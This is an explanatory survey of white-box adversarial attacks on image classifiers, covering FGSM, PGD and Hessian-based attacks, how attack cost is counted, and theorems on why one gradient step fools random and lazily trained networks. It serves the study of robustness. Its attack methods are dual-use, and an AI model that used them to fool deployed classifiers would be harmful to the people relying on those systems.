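# White-box adversarial attacks on neural networks: how one-step, multi-step and second-order methods compare in success and cost

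## What an attack optimises, and how its success and cost are counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the model is a neural network that sorts photographs into classes, and the alteration is a pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. A white-box adversarial attack finds such a pattern using full access to the network, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This access lets the attacker compute derivatives, which give the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel changes. White-box attacks differ mainly in which derivatives they use and how often they recompute them. Both choices affect how many images the attack causes the network to misclassify and how much computation it needs.

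Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace adversarial attacks to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by deliberately changing the body of an e-mail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for image classifiers. For every network and sample they tried, a surprisingly small change produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial patterns about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero.

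### The threat model and the two problems

Counting an attack's successes requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide threat models into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the workings of any defence. Researchers deliberately assume this much knowledge, as cryptographers have long done, because a network that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting in robustness research, because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. Percentages from different threat models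 are not comparable. For example, *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the success rate of a backdoor planted during training and the performance loss caused by an adversarial patch measure different risks.

Some notation makes the goal exact. Let x be an image, written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct class. The network turns x into a score for each class and picks the highest. A loss function L(x, y) grows as the network's answer gets worse; the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the result must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. There are two ways to pose the problem. The fixed-budget form is

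maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. The minimum-norm form is

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the network misclassifying x + δ.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the fixed-budget form. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm form but could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

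The loss in the fixed-budget form stands in for classification error, which is a step function. The error is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative gives the attacker no direction to move in. Cross-entropy has a useful slope but tracks the error only loosely. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer, since the right class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one. In between, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so an attack can raise the loss substantially without causing an error.

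Both problems need a measure of the size of the change to the input. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Each image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 values. These are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and divided by 255 before being passed to the network. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference budgets for this dataset as 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.

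The L-infinity budget lets each of the 3,072 values rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. If all of them move the full eight levels, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets the attacker shift a single value by 127 levels, which the L-infinity budget forbids, or spread the change over the whole image at 2.3 levels per value. Neither norm matches human perception well, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits represent real attackers poorly. They defend the limits because they are precise, and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also point out that a budget can be too large to make sense, since an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle.

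An attack can aim for any error (an untargeted attack) or for one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Some wrong classes are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an attacker who wants any error can target several wrong classes in turn and keep the best result. This often works better than pushing away from the right answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one multi-step gradient attack both ways against networks built to resist attack. Targeting the nine most likely wrong classes lowered accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons on colour-image benchmarks. For one defence, it left 35.93%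 of the images correctly classified, against 48.41% for the untargeted version. The targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version five, so extra computation may explain some of the gain.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

An attack's success rate, s, is the share of correctly classified test images that it turns into errors within the budget. If a network classifies a share A of all test images correctly without an attack, its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack, is A(1 − s). Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with AutoAttack, their ensemble of three gradient attacks and one that only queries the network. AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 87.14% to 44.04%, so its success rate was 1 − 44.04/87.14, or 49.5%.

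Papers differ in how they count success. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts an image that the network already gets wrong as a success with a perturbation of size zero. Its success rate is therefore one minus robust accuracy, and the same numbers would give a success rate of 56%. Robust accuracy is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

Robust accuracy under a given attack is an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find one. The gap can be large. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of them. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of the models, and one defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

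Different attacks succeed on different images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. In Croce and Hein's tests of one CIFAR-10 defence, the best of four attacks left 31.19% of the images correctly classified, and all four together left 29.35%.

A minimum-norm attack also gives more information than a fixed-budget attack. It returns a distance for each image, and sorting these distances gives the success rate at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives the success rate at one ε and has to be run again for each other budget. Each distance is only an upper bound on the smallest one possible. The choice of ε can also change how defences rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 moved by at least five places.

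### Order and steps

Discussions of attack strength tend to run together two properties: the order of the derivatives that an attack uses, and the number of steps it takes. The order is easiest to see in the Taylor expansion of the loss around the original image. With y fixed and left out of the notation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of d slopes, one for each pixel value. H is the input Hessian, a d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th slope changes as the j-th pixel value changes. The weights stay fixed, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. The term gᵀδ describes a tilted plane that touches the loss surface at x, and ½ δᵀHδ describes how the surface bends away from that plane.

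Halving the perturbation halves the gradient term and quarters the curvature term, so for a small enough budget only the plane matters. Whether 8/255 is small enough has to be tested, and it differs between networks. The gradient may also vanish at x, leaving only the curvature term. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) presents an attack that assumes this, on the grounds that adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) often makes the loss flat around ordinary images.

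A first-order attack uses g alone, and a second-order attack uses H as well. The number of steps is a separate matter: it is how many times the attacker moves the image and takes fresh derivatives at the new point. Mądry and colleagues apply the term "first-order" to any attack that relies only on gradients, so a thousand-step gradient attack is still first-order. Such an attack does respond to curvature indirectly, because the gradient at the new point differs from the old one only where the surface bends. The two properties combine freely:

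| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| **First-order** (gradient only) | FGSM | PGD |
| **Second-order** (gradient and curvature) | FHSM | Hessian-free attack |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value once, by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its slope. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller such steps and returns to the allowed region after each. FHSM, from *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), takes a single step based on the Newton direction, which points to where the quadratic model above has zero slope (g + Hδ = 0). The attack in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) applies the same condition repeatedly, with a step size and a PGD-style return to the allowed region.

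Some methods fall between first-order and second-order. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from differences between successive gradients without computing second derivatives.

### Counting passes

A forward pass runs an image through the network to compute its scores and loss. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels to compute the gradient. Because the backward pass reuses intermediate results, a gradient with 3,072 components does not take 3,072 times as much computation as the loss. *Automatic Differentiation (AutoDiff)* (Yu, 2024) shows that the whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, whatever the number of inputs.

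An attack that takes k gradient steps therefore requires k forward and k backward passes, so Scionis and colleagues count 500 steps as 1,000 passes. FGSM requires one of each, plus another forward pass if the attacker wants to check that it worked. Each restart repeats all the steps, so 40 steps from each of ten starting points require 400 forward and 400 backward passes.

Curvature costs more, though less than the size of H suggests, because an attack can usually make do with the Hessian's effect on one direction v at a time. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along v. One way to get it is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance h between them:

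Hv ≈ [g(x + hv) − g(x)] / h.

An attacker who already has g(x) has to compute one more gradient. *SOAR* (2020), a training method built on the same quadratic model of the loss, uses a finite-difference step of this kind. *Why HVP, not full H* instead gives a few lines of code that compute Hv exactly, as the gradient of the scalar gᵀv with respect to the image.

*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a Hessian-vector product in theory takes about as much computation as a gradient, although many practitioners think it takes too much to be practical. A PyTorch forum discussion, *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, measures the computation in units of one forward pass. Differentiating twice takes four units: one for the forward pass, one for the first backward pass and two for the second. Another arrangement takes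 three. A plain gradient takes two, so a Hessian-vector product from scratch takes one and a half to two times as much computation as a gradient. If the attacker needs the gradient anyway, the product adds about one gradient's worth of computation.

Practical second-order attacks use Hessian-vector products because the full matrix H quickly becomes too large to work with. For a 32 × 32 × 3 image, H has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million, and takes up 38 MB in 32-bit numbers. That is manageable for one image but awkward for a batch of 128, which needs 4.8 GB. An image of 224 × 224 × 3 values, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, has 150,528 coordinates. Its Hessian has 22.7 billion entries and takes up about 90 GB, nearly all the memory of the 94 GB graphics processor on which Scionis and colleagues ran their experiments. Computing this matrix column by column would take 150,528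 Hessian-vector products, and a multi-step attack would have to repeat the computation at each step.

The amount of computation an attack needs rarely matters to a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues see few plausible situations in which someone could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that increasing an attack's running time from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. Computation matters more to defenders, because adversarial training runs an attack on every training image repeatedly. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes several times as much computation as training with a one-step attack.

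Running time is a poor way to compare attacks. An attack's steps must run in sequence, because each needs the gradient at the point where the previous step ended. Separate images, restarts and target classes don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. Ten successive steps may therefore take nearly ten times as long as ten one-step attempts from different starting points, even though both use the same number of passes. Hardware also differs between papers, as does code quality. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 runs, for example, APGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD, used fewer passes than PGD but took 712 seconds, compared with 282 for PGD.

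Iteration counts can also mislead, because one iteration can involve many passes through the network. APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The untargeted form of FAB, another attack in Croce and Hein's study, needs the gradient of every class score at each iteration, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Against networks with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients for each APGD step. Cinà and colleagues also list restarts and internal searches for good settings as sources of hidden computation. AutoAttack's setting of 100 iterations applies to each run separately. It uses one untargeted APGD run, nine targeted APGD runs and nine targeted FAB runs, so an image that withstands every run goes through 1,900 gradient iterations, followed by 5,000 queries from the gradient-free attack.

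Passes are also a rough unit of computation. A backward pass usually takes somewhat longer than a forward one, and a pass through a large network takes more computation than a pass through a small one, so pass counts are a fair way to compare attacks only on the same network.

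## One gradient step, and why it can be enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a quick alternative to the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. They derived it from their argument that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave much like linear functions, so the perturbation that works best on a linear function should also fool a network. Since 2021, several groups have proved versions of this claim for networks with random weights, and a few have extended parts of it to trained networks.

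### The best step on a tangent plane

FGSM ignores the curvature term in the Taylor expansion and treats the loss as a plane, L(x) + gᵀδ. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Together the terms give

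δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain in loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. No other perturbation within the budget reaches a higher point on the plane. Only the sign of each slope matters. A pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because under the L-infinity norm moving it uses up none of the budget for the others. The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping reduces the gain, but the clipped image is still the best valid one on the plane, since the range also limits each value separately.

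An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the two are equal when δ points along the gradient. The best step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂. For example, if the gradient is (3, −1) and the budget is 0.1, the L-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1) and gains 0.4, while the L2 step is about (0.095, −0.032) and gains 0.32. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the L2 version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the L-infinity and L2 steps as cases of one rule, in which the gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is L1 for an L-infinity budget and L2 for an L2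 budget.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a step can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier computes a score wᵀx + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and answers "ship" when the score is positive. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and an image of a ship has a score of 1.5. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063, but all 3,072 together lower it by 1.93, to −0.43, and the classifier no longer answers "ship". Noise of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by 0.00063 × √3072, or 0.035.

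In general, if a linear classifier has d inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, the attack shifts the score by εmd, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however large d is. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images typically store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Changes that small should not affect a classifier's output, but they can add up to a large shift in the score of a linear classifier with enough inputs.

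The shift grows in proportion to d only if the weights keep their size as d grows, and in that case the score grows too. If the input values have a typical size of 1 and their signs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the score is typically about m√d, so the shift is about ε√d times the score. At ε = 8/255, this ratio is 0.9 for an MNIST digit with 784 values, 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12 for an image of 224 × 224 × 3 values. The theorems below also contain √d.

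FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, even though the loss is curved. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. This loss depends on the image only through the margin y(wᵀx + b), and it rises whenever the margin falls. The strongest perturbation is therefore the one that reduces the margin most. This is the FGSM step, which reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. With three or more classes, the FGSM step is no longer guaranteed to be the strongest, because cross-entropy combines several scores, each with its own weights, and the strongest perturbation depends on which wrong class overtakes the right one.

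### The first error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the formula where it is exact, on a logistic regression model that told MNIST 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They then applied it to models for which the formula is only an approximation. With ε still at 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

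These budgets are not comparable with today's. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel in effect records either ink or no ink, and that people easily read the altered digits. They had also rescaled their CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 does not translate directly into pixel levels. But they also showed that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, misclassified one ImageNet photograph after a change of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

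A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues separates the direction of the perturbation from its size. They trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, moving each pixel by plus or minus ε in one run and by a random amount up to ε in another. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively. Random noise of this size gives little protection because it is almost never aligned with the gradient.

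They took the success of a one-step method as evidence that networks are nearly linear. The evidence is indirect, since a step can change the predicted class even if the loss doesn't follow its tangent plane closely. Some early results are even evidence against near-linearity. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32 pixel levels. If the loss were exactly linear, a budget sixteen times as large would increase it by sixteen times as much, and one would expect the error rate to rise by far more than six percentage points.

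### Random two-layer networks

For one class of networks, mathematicians have been able to settle how close to linear the function is. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of k neurons and a single output,

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)].

Each neuron takes a weighted sum w·x of the input and passes it through an activation function ψ. The network adds up the results with coefficients a, each randomly 1 or −1, and the sign of its output f(x) is the predicted class. The network is untrained, and its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d, so each vector w has a length close to 1. The input is any fixed vector of length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1.

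The argument rests on three sizes. Start with the output. Each weighted sum w·x is a standard normal variable, so f(x) adds up k terms of moderate size with random signs. Such a sum is typically about √k, and dividing by √k leaves a number of order 1. The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_kψ′(w_k·x)w_k],

a sum of k vectors of length about 1 with random signs. The same reasoning gives it a length of order 1.

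The Hessian is much smaller. Along a fixed direction u, the curvature of f is a similar sum in which each neuron contributes (w·u)² times ψ″(w·x). Since w spreads its length evenly over d dimensions, (w·u)² is about 1/d, and so is the curvature. The norm of the Hessian is the largest curvature over all directions. There are so many directions that this maximum is about √d times the typical value, or about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

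A Hessian norm of 1/√d means that moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d. The gradient has a length of about 1, so it hardly changes until r is comparable to √d. The attacker only needs to bring an output of about 1 below zero along a slope of about 1, which takes a step whose length does not grow with d. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. If we ignore constants, a step of length 1 is 1.8% of the length of the input, changes the gradient by at most 2%, and changes the output by an amount within 0.01 of the tangent plane's prediction.

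Bubeck and colleagues describe this landscape by length scale around x. At the macroscopic scale, where moves are comparable to √d, the length of the input, the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, where moves are much shorter than √d, the function is essentially linear, and adversarial examples already exist. Networks with the ReLU activation, ψ(t) = max(0, t), also have a microscopic scale, where moves are much shorter than 1 and the gradient can jump.

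### The key lemma

The step from "the gradient hardly changes" to "the class flips" is a short lemma that holds for any function with a gradient almost everywhere. Suppose that the attacker wants to change the output by an amount η. On a tangent plane, the step η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² does this exactly, and its length is |η|/‖∇f(x)‖. On the real function, the lemma bounds the error:

|f(after the step) − (f(x) + η)| ≤ |η| · (largest change in the gradient within that distance) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

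If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length along the step, the output differs from the intended value by at most 0.1|η|.

To prove the lemma, let h(t) be the output after a fraction t of the step, so that h(0) = f(x) and h(1) is the final value. By the chain rule, h′(t) is the inner product of the step and the gradient at the current point. If the gradient stayed the same along the step, h′(t) would equal η. Otherwise, h′(t) differs from η by the inner product of the step and the change in the gradient, which Cauchy–Schwarz bounds by the length of the step times the size of that change. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the lemma.

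Bubeck and colleagues choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and at least ten times its magnitude, and they show that the gradient changes by at most a tenth of a lower bound on its length. If f(x) = 1 and η = −10, the linear approximation gives −9 with an error of at most 1, so the output ends up between −10 and −8. The factor of ten is only for convenience in the proof. With the gradient constant to within 10%, η = −1.2 would be enough to make the output negative, between −0.32 and −0.08.

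The resulting theorem holds for any smooth, non-constant activation whose slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. For a chosen failure probability γ, a single gradient step of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ) flips the class with probability at least 1 − γ. This probability is over the random draw of the weights, with the input fixed beforehand. The width k can range from a modest minimum to nearly exponential in d. The upper limit arises because Bubeck and colleagues have to control the gradient at every point of a ball at once. They do this by checking a finite grid of points, which must be finer for a wider network.

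The theorem concerns a step along the gradient itself, which is the L2 attack, but FGSM's sign step should work too, by the same argument. The gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian with a typical size of 1/√d, so their absolute values add up to about 0.8√d. A sign step with an L-infinity budget of 1.25/√d therefore shifts the output by about 1. For d = 3,072, that budget is 0.023, on inputs with values of typical size 1. The step's L2 length is 1.25, well inside the range where the function is almost linear.

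### The ReLU case

The Hessian argument doesn't work for ReLU. ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. The network's gradient still changes every time a neuron switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues bound that change directly by counting switches.

A neuron switches between x and x + δ only if adding w·δ flips the sign of w·x. The sum w·x is a standard normal variable, while w·δ has a typical size of only ‖δ‖/√d, so a switch requires w·x to be close to zero. Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability of a switch by ‖δ‖√(2 log d / d) + 1/d. For a step of length 1 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 7%. The exact probability is the angle between x and x + δ divided by π, which is 0.6% when the step is at right angles to x. Few neurons therefore switch, and because their contributions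 have random signs, the gradient changes little.

This argument covers any single δ, but the proof has to cover all of them, including those between grid points. A smooth activation keeps the gradient from changing much between neighbouring grid points, but with ReLU even a tiny move can switch a neuron on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that, with high probability, no move between neighbouring points switches more than 4d neurons, which can change the gradient by only about √(d/k), up to a logarithmic factor. This change is negligible only if the hidden layer is much wider than the input, so their ReLU theorem requires a width above a constant times d log²d. The width must also be below roughly exp(d^0.24).

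Those limits are far apart only for enormous inputs. If all the unspecified constants in the theorem equalled 1, no width would satisfy both conditions until d passed about 2.4 million, the size of a colour image of 900 × 900 pixels. The theorem describes a trend for large d, so experiments have to show what happens at ordinary sizes. For each combination of d and k, Bubeck and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, testing 100 random networks on 100 random inputs each. They looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the class. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found one every time. As d and k grew, the multiple and the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though the deeper ones needed larger d and k before every trial succeeded.

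The random ReLU network also has a universal perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof also works if the attacker steps along a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k, a direction that does not depend on the input. An attacker who knows the weights could compute this direction once and use it on every input.

### Deeper networks and other activations

In 2020 Daniely and Shacham proved that a series of small gradient steps finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks whose layers shrink rapidly. For a network with one hidden layer, this means far fewer neurons than input values. They conjectured that the shrinking was unnecessary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved this for any fixed number of layers and showed that a single step is enough. The layers may widen or narrow, as long as the widest is not exponentially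 wider than the narrowest. Their theorem also covers hidden layers about as wide as the input, which the two earlier proofs did not cover.

In a deep network, a switched neuron in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient between two points as a sum with one term per layer, each isolating the switches in that layer. They then bound each term by following a small ball around x as the layers transform it. The narrowest layer so far, which they call the bottleneck, matters most because the image of the ball has no more dimensions than the bottleneck has neurons, however wide the later layers are. This limit keeps the grid small enough for the proof to work.

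The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that, with ℓ hidden layers, the output is at most about 2^ℓ and the gradient's length is at least 1/2^(ℓ+1). On these bounds alone, the attacker's step may have to grow in proportion to 4^ℓ, a factor of about a million for ten hidden layers. The experiments with six layers suggest that these worst-case bounds are pessimistic.

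Some limit on depth is unavoidable, however. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers is at least d³ and the layers are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 the output is almost the same for every input of a given length. Such a network puts all of those inputs into one class, so it has no adversarial examples among them but is useless as a classifier. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two inputs that start 90° apart are about 71° apart after the first layer and about 60° apart after the second, and after enough layers they point in nearly the same direction. Nobody has worked out how sensitivity to perturbations declines at depths between these extremes.

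*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width for both two-layer and deeper networks. Very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, so it would have been odd if they suddenly became robust at exponential width, and the paper shows that they do not. The result also covers almost any activation function in use, since it requires only that the function's slope exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial.

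Montanari and Wu's proof needs to show less than earlier proofs, which showed that f is nearly linear in every direction around x. An attacker who takes one step along the gradient only needs f to be nearly linear along that line. But the gradient depends on the same random weights as f, so it can't be treated as an independent direction. Montanari and Wu observe that the weights determine which neurons are active at x only through the k numbers w·x. They split each weight vector into a part along x, which fixes those numbers, and a part at right angles to x, which is independent of them and remains random. It follows that the gradient is almost entirely a Gaussian vector at right angles to x. Repeating this argument gives the distribution of the output after the step.

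This distribution gives success rates for wide networks and large inputs. The output before the step is Gaussian, and the step shifts it by a fixed amount towards zero, so the class flips if the output was closer to zero than that amount. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Montanari and Wu's formulas imply that a step of length r flips the class with the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −r and r, which is 68% for length 1, 95% for length 2 and 99.7% for length 3. A random linear function gives the same figures.

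The standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10 images is 0.5. If an image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, its length is 27.7, and the budget is 1.8% of that. In the theorems' rescaled units, this is a step of length 1, which is enough to flip a random network's output on about two thirds of inputs. These rates hold in the limit of large width and input dimension. Montanari and Wu also prove a bound for finite sizes, but its error terms shrink only with the fourth root of the width and of the input dimension, so making both ten thousand times larger reduces these terms by a factor of ten.

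### Convolutional networks

All of these theorems concern fully connected networks, in which every neuron has its own weight for every input. Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. They have far fewer independent random weights, so the usual averaging arguments do not apply directly.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, got around this with geometry. In high dimensions, if two classes each occupy a sizeable share of a sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies close to the boundary between them. The argument proves that adversarial examples exist nearby for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. Montanari and Wu remark that arguments of this kind explain why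 adversarial examples are everywhere but leave open why one gradient step is enough to reach them.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of constant length flips the class in a random convolutional network. Their proof uses the same three ingredients as that of Bubeck and colleagues: a bounded output, a minimum gradient length, and a gradient that changes by at most a third of that length over the distance required. Their new contribution is a bound on how much one convolutional layer can stretch its input. They use a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into many small independent blocks, then apply standard results on random matrices to each. The theorem assumes smooth activations, constant depth and layers that do not widen much. They conjecture that it extends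 to ReLU.

A perturbation of relative size 1/√d is essentially the smallest that can work. Daniely and Mehalel explain that for a random linear function, the distance from x to the boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d, so no attack can change the classification with a much smaller perturbation, however many steps it takes. On such functions, using more steps or curvature information therefore offers almost no improvement.

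### From random weights to trained ones

All of these theorems fix the input before the weights are drawn. Training destroys this independence because it adjusts the weights to the data, and the gradient at a training image may then look nothing like a random vector. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) make this objection to the work on random networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. A trained ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of the linear pieces than a random direction does. The paper counts this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

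The random-network argument still holds after a little training. A very wide network may be able to fit its data while each weight moves only slightly, which theorists call lazy training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) consider two-layer ReLU networks of width m in which every neuron's weight vector stays within a constant divided by √m of its random starting point. A move this small can switch only about √m of the m neurons on or off at a given input. The output therefore stays of order 1, the gradient keeps its length, and one gradient step of relative size about 1/√d still flips the class.

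The theorem holds with high probability for all such networks at once, regardless of which algorithm moved the weights. Even adversarial training cannot produce a robust network if the weights stay this close to their starting values. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) similarly concludes that, with a large random initialisation, a lazily trained network keeps the fragility it had before training.

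Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST images of 0s and 1s, at sizes from d = 25 to d = 784 pixels. Their lazily trained networks had test errors below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that flipped the class shrank roughly as 1/√d. They also trained networks adversarially, keeping the weights close to their starting values, and attacked them with PGD. Robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly larger than 5/√d of the image's length, which is 18% for a full-size digit. The theorem requires nearly nine million neurons for full-size images, but the networks tested on them had at most 100,000, so the effect also occurs in smaller networks than the theorem covers.

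In the same experiments, when Wang and colleagues let the weights move somewhat further, beyond about 25/√m, adversarial training produced ordinary two-layer networks that completely withstood PGD at a perturbation of 20% of the image's length. In this simple task, then, the networks were fragile because their weights stayed close to their random starting values, and the argument holds only in that range.

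Networks that train for longer can be fragile for a different reason. Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). Their training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network exists for such data. If each training example has its own neuron, an attacker has to move an example a distance proportional to √d to change the network's answer. Gradient flow instead converges to a network in which a perturbation of length about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples, flips the answer for every one of them. If n is proportional to d, this length is constant, as in a random network.

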